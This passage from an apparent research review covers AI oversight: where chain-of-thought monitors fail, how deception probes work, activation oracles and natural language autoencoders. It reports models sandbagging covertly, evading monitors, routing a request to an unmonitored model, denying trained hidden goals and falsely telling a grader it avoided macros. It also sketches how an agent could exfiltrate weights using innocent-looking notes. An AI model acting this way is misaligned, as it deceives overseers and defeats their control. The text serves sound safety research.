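The near-perfect results in the right-hand column also call for some caution, partly because attacking a decoy server is blatant. For the sabotage test, OpenAI used a monitor built for that environment and designed to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. OpenAI's regular monitoring system has to rank its alerts, and Astra sometimes avoided the top rank, which pages the security team. In one run, Astra redirected a request to an unmonitored model, and even the specialised full-context monitor failed to flag it.

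Reading the chain of thought can make a monitor worse. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which the later GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it read only the record of actions, and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought. By contrast, adding the chain of thought had greatly improved detection in OpenAI's early experiment with coding agents. Perhaps the agent's justifications led the monitor to excuse acts it would otherwise have flagged, but OpenAI has not explained the result or said how many records it covers.

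In a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Monitors that could read both the reasoning and the actions still caught the sabotage and escape attempts.

### Underperforming without leaving a trace

Sandbagging is the clearest failure because the monitors that read actions also missed it. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, with three attempts at each. When OpenAI told them to underperform, both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The monitor then judged the questions that a model normally answered correctly but now got wrong.

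When OpenAI also told the models to evade detection, the CoT-only monitor still caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's. Both models lost the same amount of accuracy, so the difference can't be due to Astra sandbagging less. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system read the full transcripts and caught almost nothing from either model, whether or not they were trying to evade detection.

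On 50 internal coding tasks, the regular monitor caught less than half of Astra's sandbagging even when Astra made no special effort to hide it. Sol did not sandbag on these tasks even when OpenAI told it to, so the monitor's detection rates for the two models cannot be compared. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

Developers use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a developer required stricter safeguards above 75% accuracy, for example, a model that deliberately scored 68.9% would avoid them.

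A model could also mislead tests of monitorability. When OpenAI told Astra to make its reasoning harder to monitor, a monitor caught less of Astra's cheating on coding problems. Astra did not become easier to monitor when told to, and Sol's results barely changed with either instruction. A misaligned model with Astra's ability could therefore reason openly during a test and make its reasoning harder to monitor afterwards.

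The loss of monitorability also makes it harder to interpret OpenAI's main reassurance, that Astra is better aligned than Sol. OpenAI bases this partly on its monitors, which flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of 54,218 simulated coding tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. If none of these were false alarms, the monitors' recall would have to be 53% lower for Astra than for Sol to account for the whole improvement. That seems unlikely, since much of the flagged misbehaviour, such as using a password without permission, is visible in the model's actions. But some of the apparent improvement could be misbehaviour that the monitors no longer recognised.

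### More control over the text

Astra is also much better at following instructions about its own reasoning. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, it followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length because longer ones are harder to control. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight kinds of instruction that OpenAI reported.

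In one example, Astra filled its chain of thought with a description of sunlight on a desk and still answered a trivia question correctly. Recalling a fact takes little reasoning, so Astra didn't need its chain of thought to answer, which makes the example less alarming. The UK AI Security Institute also found a large increase in its own test, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra, with control weakening as the reasoning grew longer.

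Chen and colleagues found it reassuring that models could not keep even a single word out of their reasoning. That reassurance no longer applies to Astra when it reasons briefly.

### How much Astra can do without writing

OpenAI also turned off Astra's written reasoning. Astra could do far more than earlier models in this mode, even on tasks that required an immediate numerical answer, which prevented it from doing its reasoning in tool calls or the final response instead.

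The UK AI Security Institute tried to put a number on this by measuring Astra's no-CoT time horizon on competition mathematics. This is the length of problem, in human working time, that a model solves half the time without writing any reasoning. The usual way to estimate a time horizon is to fit a curve to the model's successes and failures:

log-odds of success = b × (log₂ H − log₂ t)

Here t is the time a person needs, H is the horizon, and b describes how quickly the chance of success falls as problems get longer. When t equals H, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is 50%. If b were 1, the model would solve about 88% of problems that are a quarter as long as its horizon and about 12% of problems that are four times as long as its horizon.

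The institute estimated 30.9 minutes for Astra, about 8.6 times its estimate of 3.6 minutes for Sol. It warned that the figure for Astra might be too high because of contamination, meaning the model may have seen some of the problems or their solutions in training. A model can instantly recall a solution that would take a person half an hour to find. The institute had limited time for testing, and did not test Astra as an agent or check whether the model could evade a monitor.

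*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. According to the paper, reliable measurements will need new, longer tasks. Even the bottom of the range is more than twice the institute's figure for Sol, so a large increase seems more likely than not, but the exact number is uncertain.

A 30-minute horizon does not mean Astra can secretly think for 30 minutes. A transformer may recall some of the steps that a person works through one at a time, and do others in parallel. An agent trying to evade a company's security also has to keep responding to what it finds, whereas competition problems come with everything needed to solve them. However, an agent runs a forward pass for every token of every command, so it has many chances to do a little unwritten reasoning.

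The institute found that the reasoning Astra does write is more compressed than Sol's and contains more phrases with unclear meanings, though people can generally follow it. Outside monitors usually have to rely on OpenAI's summaries of the reasoning, and up to 80% of those summaries were missing from the institute's long cybersecurity runs.

### What changes across a model's development

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, studies how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and data generated by other models affect monitorability. As proxies, it measures what a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control one. The models ranged from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to Inc. Russia.

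OpenAI found that better pretraining and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. It measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For a text of N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log P(each token | the tokens before it)

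The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports a log-perplexity of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later model that produced important results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms averaged over tokens, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token rose from about 40% to 47%.

People often write down an answer without showing how they reached it. A model that has to predict that answer does better if it can work it out within a single forward pass, so getting better at this kind of prediction makes written steps less necessary.

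Neither proxy measures monitorability directly. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write about it, and Dhoot found that models did this with hints they could have decoded without writing. Following formatting instructions may also not make a model better at deceiving a monitor. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, the more controllable models were no more successful at evading monitors.

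OpenAI calls the proxies imperfect but still concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. Astra's results support this, since both proxies rose and monitoring did worse in direct tests. But results from one model can't establish how much monitorability falls for a given rise in either proxy.

### Why reinforcement learning had opposite effects

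In OpenAI's tests on Astra, controllability rose as reinforcement learning went on. This seems to contradict the March 2026 result from Chen and colleagues, in which such training made the small open model OLMo-3-7B much less controllable. OpenAI notes that controllability had not risen this way in its own earlier models either.

The two results can both be true because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever helps a model earn its particular rewards. The Decoder describes the March experiment as training with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards for results a program can check, such as the answer to a sum. If successful attempts usually begin with the same words and follow the same pattern, training will make that pattern harder to change. Van Deventer and colleagues found that a larger OLMo model had a habit of opening with "Okay", which may be one such pattern.

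Astra's training probably covered a much wider range of work. Pachocki says that modern models mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, and that developers have to supervise many of those messages. A model that learns to adjust its messages to suit their readers might learn to adjust its reasoning too. The length of the reasoning may also matter, since controllability will tend to fall when training makes reasoning longer and rise when training makes it shorter. No one has tested either explanation directly, but the March result was never good evidence that more reinforcement learning would keep lowering controllability in every model.

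### Competing explanations for Astra's decline

OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no grader put significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, and "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the increase in controllability. It found that this increase correlates with the increase in what models can do without a chain of thought. This has led some of its researchers to attribute the increase in controllability to a general jump in intelligence.

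Better pretraining is a good explanation for at least part of the change. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved from GPT-5.3 onwards. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of this curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used little test data. Pretraining also doesn't fully explain the timing, because Sol came after GPT-5.3, when pretraining was already improving, but its no-CoT time horizon was only 3.6 minutes. If pretraining caused nearly all of the increase, either Astra's base model must have improved unusually sharply or contamination has inflated the estimate.

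Architecture could account for some of the rest. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* linked Astra's reported recurrent depth to the model revealing less of its thinking. OpenAI's denial concerns controllability, so it is narrower than it may appear. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as extra depth should. Pachocki's statement that Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth limits how large the effect could be, but it could still be significant because an extra round of computation can sometimes replace many written steps.

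Training data is a plausible cause of the increase in controllability. Model-generated data may contain examples of reasoning that follows instructions closely, and recent internet text includes a lot of discussion of how companies monitor their models. Anwar and colleagues made one of their test models less monitorable by training it on synthetic documents, so data can reduce monitorability even when nobody penalises the chain of thought. Their experiment used a deliberately altered model, so it does not show how much such data affected Astra.

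Direct pressure from graders has the least evidence, though OpenAI has missed accidental grading before and outsiders can't check its records. Indirect pressure seems more likely. Rewarding quick answers to save money also rewards brevity, and brevity explains most of Astra's decline in the ordinary tests. But even when Astra wrote at length, it still left out the influence of the patient's suggestion, which brevity does not explain.

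The best-supported explanation is therefore that pretraining and probably some extra depth reduced Astra's need to write, while reinforcement learning and perhaps model-generated data gave it more control over what it wrote. The published evidence doesn't show how much each contributed to the decline, because Astra differs from Sol in all of them. A developer could remove loops or stop rewarding brevity, though this would reduce performance somewhat. But if the main cause is better pretraining, preventing the decline would mean giving up some of the improvement that makes new models useful.

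### Whether a harmful plan needs incriminating notes

OpenAI suggests that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to misbehaviour that a model can carry out without a chain of thought. The main evidence is an experiment in which Astra had to solve a mathematics problem secretly while doing a software task. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so it could not solve them without a chain of thought. Astra solved them, but a full-context monitor noticed every time. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed in text about something else.

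A harmful plan might require a lot of writing, none of it incriminating. For example, an agent that maintains a company's servers might plan to copy a model's weights to an outside computer. It would need notes on which machines have free disk space, when the backups run and how much network traffic is normal at night, but an honest maintenance agent would write the same notes. Only the purpose of the notes would be incriminating, and that thought may be short enough that the agent doesn't need to write it down.

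The mathematics experiment cannot rule this out, because the side problem was unrelated to the software task. Any written steps toward solving it would look out of place, and OpenAI had told the monitor to look for irrelevant mathematics. The maintenance agent's notes, however, would look like part of its assigned work.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's view. In the sandbox test, Astra evaded the CoT-only monitor less often at higher effort, apparently because it was more likely to mention its hidden task when it wrote more. A long plan also tends to run into obstacles. If the company's firewall blocked the transfer, the agent would have to find another way to get the weights out, which would be harder to reason about without mentioning the aim. The transfer would also appear in the record of actions.

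OpenAI's claim is therefore a reasonable description of how Astra tends to get caught, but it does not establish a limit on what a model could hide. It is least reassuring about harms that involve no suspicious action. For example, an agent that wanted a safety experiment to fail could write pages of competent notes and make one poor choice that looked like an honest mistake.

A better test would use a secret task whose intermediate steps also help with the assigned work, so that the monitor could not catch the model just by finding something irrelevant. Apollo Research has begun a broader investigation. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will assess several claims, including that the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable.

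## Classifiers that read a model's activations

A probe may be able to detect something a model leaves out of its text, because the computation behind it still takes place in the activations. Google uses probes in its Gemini products to detect attempted misuse.

A probe learns whatever best separates its two sets of training examples, which may not be what the developer intended. With the agent that altered the test, a probe might respond to the topic (editing test files), to a false statement (such as a report that the bug is fixed), to the intention to mislead the user, or even to a lasting goal of scoring well whatever users want. The evidence that probes can detect topics is good, and the evidence on false statements has improved a lot in 2026. The evidence on intentions and lasting goals is much weaker.

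### How a linear probe works

The developer first collects labelled examples, such as replies known to be honest and replies known to be false. They run each reply through the model and record the activations h at one layer, often near the middle. For each token, h is a vector of thousands of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

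The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the weights w and the constant b until false replies score close to 1 and honest ones close to 0.

Suppose h had only two numbers, and training settled on the weights (1, −1) and the constant −1:

| Reply | h | w·h + b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1, 2) | 1 − 2 − 1 = −2 | 0.12 |
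| Honest | (3, 4) | 3 − 4 − 1 = −2 | 0.12 |
| False | (3, 0) | 3 − 0 − 1 = 2 | 0.88 |
| False | (5, 2) | 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 | 0.88 |

Neither number alone separates the honest replies from the false ones, since both groups include a reply with a first number of 3 and a reply with a second number of 2. But the difference between the two numbers is −1 in the honest replies and 3 in the false ones. On a graph of the two numbers, a straight line would separate the groups, which is why the probe is called linear.

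A real reply has many tokens, so the developer also has to combine their results. Suppose a reply has three tokens with activations of (2, 2), (4, 1) and (3, 2). The values of w·h + b are −1, 2 and 0. Their average is about 0.33, which gives a score of 0.58, while the highest value gives 0.88. The developer then sets a threshold using harmless replies, just as with a text monitor. If the threshold for averaged scores were 0.7, the probe would not flag this reply.

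Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations to write its reply. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token. A separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion, or about two million times as many. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a saving of around a million times in its experiments. This makes it practical for a developer to run a probe on every token, but outsiders can't run one without access to the model's activations.

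### Detecting topics and kinds of request

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, where the model's response could have serious consequences. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. The researchers had to remove examples in which a single word, such as "trivial", gave away the answer, because a probe could have learned to detect those words instead of the stakes.

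The researchers read activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B and tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model monitor caught 55%. Neither is good enough to use alone where false alarms affect users. But when the researchers sent only the probe's least certain cases to a language model and averaged the two scores, the combination did better than either method using the same amount of compute. Adding as few as 32 training examples from the setting where the probe would be used also improved the probe significantly.

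In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on prompts that differed from the training data. In one test, they buried a harmful request in a very long prompt full of ordinary computer code. In another, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise the request as part of a story.

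| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Probe that Google selected | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

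The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because the harmless tokens outweighed the harmful ones. If 100 tokens have a value of 5 and the other 899,900 have a value of −1, the average is still almost exactly −1. Using the highest value avoids this problem, but the longer the prompt, the more likely it is that some harmless token has a high value by chance. The probe Google selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest of them. Training an ordinary probe on long prompts worked about as well but made training 22 times as expensive.

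The selected probe was over 10,000 times cheaper to run than a language model. Its error rate, weighted most heavily toward false alarms on ordinary traffic, was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending the most uncertain 8% of cases to Flash brought the error rate below that of either method alone, though the error bars were wide.

The probe flagged only 6.7% of short, legitimate security questions, so it detected more than the topic of cybersecurity. That was still about ten times its rate on other harmless prompts, so the topic clearly raised the score. The results for these probes show that good performance on short, familiar examples may not carry over to long agent transcripts. Because the probes look for signs of misuse in users' requests, the results don't establish whether a probe can detect misaligned behaviour by the model itself.

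### Detecting lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published an influential test of deception probes in 2025, which *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes and repeats. The training data combined instructions to be honest or deceptive with short factual statements. Each statement was missing its last five words, and the probe was trained on the activations at the last five remaining tokens. It scored a new reply by averaging over the tokens of the model's answer, excluding its reasoning.

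The tests included roleplaying scenarios and a simulation of insider trading in which a model acting as a trading bot receives an illicit tip. If the model trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported recall of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that performance only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens from all the harmless replies. It should have averaged the scores within each reply first, then set the threshold so that 1% of those averages exceeded it. With this corrected, recall on the roleplaying test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The probe's weights didn't change, so the drop came entirely from the change in threshold.

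Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. But a classifier with a high AUROC can still have poor recall at the low false positive rates a monitor needs. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims by agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts at a false positive rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%.

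In that experiment, Gemini produced the transcripts, but the researchers replayed them through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. The probe could therefore detect only information represented in GLM's activations as it processed Gemini's text. This method might do a text monitor's job with less compute, but it can't reveal information that was in Gemini's activations and missing from its text.

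### Which examples count as deception

A deception probe depends on accurate labels. The easiest way to get examples of lies is to tell a model to lie, but in one dataset made this way, described in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), the models failed to lie in 29–41% of cases. One model told to deceive the user still named the beaver when asked which mammal builds a lodge for the winter. Researchers can remove such cases by checking the answers, but even a false answer may not be deceptive.

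Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need to evaluate such detectors. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A false statement might have at least three other explanations.

A model that seems deceptive might be acting from habit. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may be planning to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that was rewarded for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalised for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which fooled the monitor,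 but it may have learned only to use harsher words for some people, with no plan to conceal anything.

The model might also be playing a part, and a model that thinks it is writing fiction may not be trying to deceive anybody. In one standard test, the prompt casts it as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own stiff posture and professional calm, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the author of such prompts most likely had, it often guessed AI safety researcher. They have the same doubt about the insider trading test.

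Finally, the prompt might have changed what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They think Gemini may have been sincere. If so, labelling the claim as a lie would train the probe to treat a sincere statement as deceptive.

The chain of thought can settle some of these cases, because a model sometimes writes that it is going to deceive the user. But labels based on such statements miss any deception the model doesn't write about. A probe could do well on these examples by responding to the written plan, and still fail when there is no plan to read. Developers most need probes for that situation, and Smith and colleagues point out that this labelling method can't test them there.

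### Whether instructed lies resemble chosen ones

These objections would matter less if a probe trained on instructed lies also caught lies that a model chose to tell. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds of lie in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some prompts told the model to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive to do so. For the incentive prompts, another model judged whether it had deceived.

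A probe trained on spontaneous lies had a balanced accuracy of 98% on instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed lies scored 89% on spontaneous ones, compared with 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. The two kinds of lie therefore seem to have much in common in this model's activations.

The transfer failed when the probe also had to identify the kind of deception. After training on instructed lies, it correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but 99.5% of honest replies. Luikham tested only one fairly old model, on scenarios that another AI model wrote. The result is still a reason to prefer spontaneous lies for training when they are available, even though they are harder to label.

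Different kinds of deception may also need different probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that matching the training instructions to the type of deception raised AUROC by an average of 0.108. On one dataset, where models under pressure contradicted facts they knew, AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697, which is still poor for a monitor. To match the instructions this way, a developer would need to know which kind of deception to expect.

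### Testing for known falsehoods instead

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid part of the labelling problem by trying to detect only whether a model states something it believes to be false, regardless of its intention. Smith and colleagues had thought this approach promising, but warned that researchers would still have to establish what the model believed.

Hollinsworth and colleagues mostly dealt with this by training on statements that contradict something earlier in the conversation, such as when a model gives a false answer, the user asks whether it answered accurately, and the model replies "Yes". Anyone reading the conversation can label that reply. The dataset contains 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, and the researchers estimate that under 1% of the labels are wrong. Their larger probes also read six layers and many tokens at once, instead of one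 layer at a time.

The researchers tested the probes on the hidden side tasks in SHADE-Arena. After each tool call, they inserted a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, followed by the answer "No" or "Yes". "No" was a lie if the agent had begun the side task. They then compared the probe's scores for the two answers.

The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor that could not read the agent's reasoning. The gap was larger at a false positive rate of 1%. On the largest Qwen3.5 model (397 billion parameters), the share of steps flagged after the side task began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher for one probe than for the text monitor. Performance improved with more training data and showed no sign of levelling off. Most of the probes also worked well on Kimi K3, one of the strongest models with public weights,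 but all did much worse on the smallest models.

This is the best evidence so far that probes can compete with text monitors at catching sabotage, though it has limits. The researchers set and tested each threshold on the same harmless steps, so a deployed probe could raise more false alarms than it did in the tests. They acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in practice. Several commercial models did worse as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests. The comparison also leaves out monitors that read the chain of thought.

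The agents had also been told to do the side task, so the experiment doesn't show that the probe would catch an agent that thought of sabotage by itself. A high score also doesn't explain why an agent committed sabotage. In the earlier case, an agent switched off security alerts because it had misread an instruction. That agent could have sincerely answered that it had done only what the user asked. A probe for statements the model knows are false should give that answer a low score, even though the action was harmful. It should also give a low score to a statement that is accurate but meant to mislead.

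### Probing for hidden goals

To test whether a probe can detect a lasting goal, researchers train models to have one and to deny it. Cooney and colleagues made 13 such models. One believed that the user was a woman. When asked, it claimed not to know the user's gender, but it used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French. The translations suggest that the model was using the belief rather than just repeating a learned denial.

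Probes did much worse on these models than on models instructed to lie. The balanced accuracy of the method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fell from 0.85 to 0.52, almost chance. The accuracy of a new probe, which read the model's answer to the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both still had an AUROC of 0.75, so the activations contained some information about the lies, but the thresholds no longer separated the cases well. A monitor that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers kept only lies that the model had acknowledged in its reasoning.

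Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results when they tested seven of these hidden behaviours and one of their own. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two involving the user's gender. Some of the models were the same, so the wider training data and larger probes probably explain much of the improvement.

A simpler method did about as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. A model can give some probability to a confession even when it writes a denial, so a developer may be able to get much of the same information without a probe. Both methods require somebody to ask about the right goal. Also, none of these models had learned to defeat a probe, and training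 a model to do so can make probes much less reliable.

The weakest result, an AUROC of 0.63, was for a model that deliberately underperformed at mathematics. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model doing this. The researchers think the model may have lacked information about its own habit until it was shown the example. If so, its denial was sincere, though false, and there was no lie to detect.

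Their own model raises the same problem for audits. When the system prompt said the user was a business customer, the model steered questions about renting computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denied doing so. With customers on the free plan, it behaved normally. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers. When free customers asked about the same goal, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, no more than its false positive rate. The training that produced the goal had still changed the model's weights, but an auditor who tested only the free version would have found no sign of it.

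## Translating activations into words

A probe can detect only what its developer trained it to detect. A developer who doesn't yet know what might be wrong with a model needs a more open-ended method, so researchers have built tools that turn activations into words.

| Tool | Input | Training | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | Rebuild the activation from a few recurring features | A list of active features, which people or models then label | No feature for a rare concept, or a misleading label |
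| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | Answer questions with known answers | An answer in words | A plausible guess based on the question |
| Natural language autoencoder | An activation | Describe the activation so that a second model can rebuild it | A short description | False details in a broadly accurate description |

### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does this for activations using a large dictionary of directions, called features. Training penalises it for using many features at once. A common version of the objective is:

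loss = ‖h − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

Here h is the activation, each dᵢ is a feature, aᵢ is how strongly that feature is active (never below zero), and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild the activation exactly with (1, 0) at strength 3 and (0, 1) at strength 4, for a total strength of 7. It could also use (0.6, 0.8) alone at strength 5, and training favours this because the penalty is smaller. Real dictionaries, like this one, usually have more features than the activation has numbers, because language models seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

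Training produces features without labels. A person or another model then looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that nothing in the training rewards features that people can understand. Researchers usually check a label by testing how well it predicts when the feature will be active, but a label can also pass if it describes something merely correlated with what activates the feature. For example, a feature labelled "cheating" might respond to any edit to a test file.

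Changing the feature and watching what the model does is a better check. When researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Those features came from a method closely related to the SAE. Analyzing a single prompt this way took a lot of human work.

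### Activation oracles

An investigator might prefer to ask questions about an activation directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer such questions. An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains a question and placeholder tokens, and the software adds the target model's activations to the oracle's own vectors at the placeholders. For the altered test, an investigator could insert activations from when the agent made the edit and ask whether the agent was trying to mislead the user.

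The training data consisted of about a million examples with known answers. In some, the target model had instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle answered questions about its behaviour. In others, the oracle answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only ten hours on one high-end chip.

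The researchers then tested the oracles on models with secrets. On 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that each hinted at a secret word but never said it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a model that followed hidden instructions written in code, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. However, on one of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did worse than a method that needed no access to activations, in which the investigator began a user's message with words like "The secret is" and let the model finish it.

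Researchers can also use an oracle to look for what extra training has changed in a model. They gave the oracle the difference between the activations of an original model and those of a version trained on risky financial advice, when both were given the same harmless prompt. The oracle identified the subject of the training about as well as existing tools did.

The wording of a question can bias an oracle's answer. If an investigator asks whether a model believes the user is Russian, the oracle may guess from the question instead of using the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings changed the scores by up to ten percent. When they asked why a model had responded as it did to a question about bypassing electronic locks,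 an oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. Their oracles were trained on much narrower data than those of Karvonen and colleagues, which probably made both problems worse.

### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoder, or NLA, removes the question. It consists of two adapted copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description of up to a few hundred words. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two vectors:

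L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the description, and AR(z) is the vector that the reconstructor produces from it. To make the error easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert it into the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstructions have an average error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced h̄ would score 0. NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

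In each round of training, the verbalizer writes descriptions and the reconstructor turns them back into vectors. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like those that led to close reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to recover the vectors more accurately from the descriptions.

This objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries that Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalised the verbalizer for moving far from that style. This works, but Claude had been told to imagine what a language model would be thinking about, so some of the plausibility of an NLA's descriptions might come from Claude's guesses. The researchers acknowledge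 that the summaries introduce unknown biases. They found little evidence that the descriptions contain a private code, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

NLAs have helped Anthropic explain some odd behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the NLA's output mentioned a Russian-speaking user well before the model replied. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

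Another case came closer to misalignment. Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are shortcuts that generate code. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The model's written output never mentioned a grader, but the NLA's output described the line as a way to mislead one. A text monitor could have flagged the false line, but the NLA's output also suggested a possible motive.

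### Why good reconstruction doesn't prove a description

Suppose an NLA describes an activation as "a coding agent is changing a test to mislead the user". Replacing "mislead the user" with "correct an error" would completely change the apparent motive, but the reconstructor could still rebuild most of the activation from the parts about coding and tests. An FVE of 0.7 also leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, so a wrong motive might make little difference to the score.

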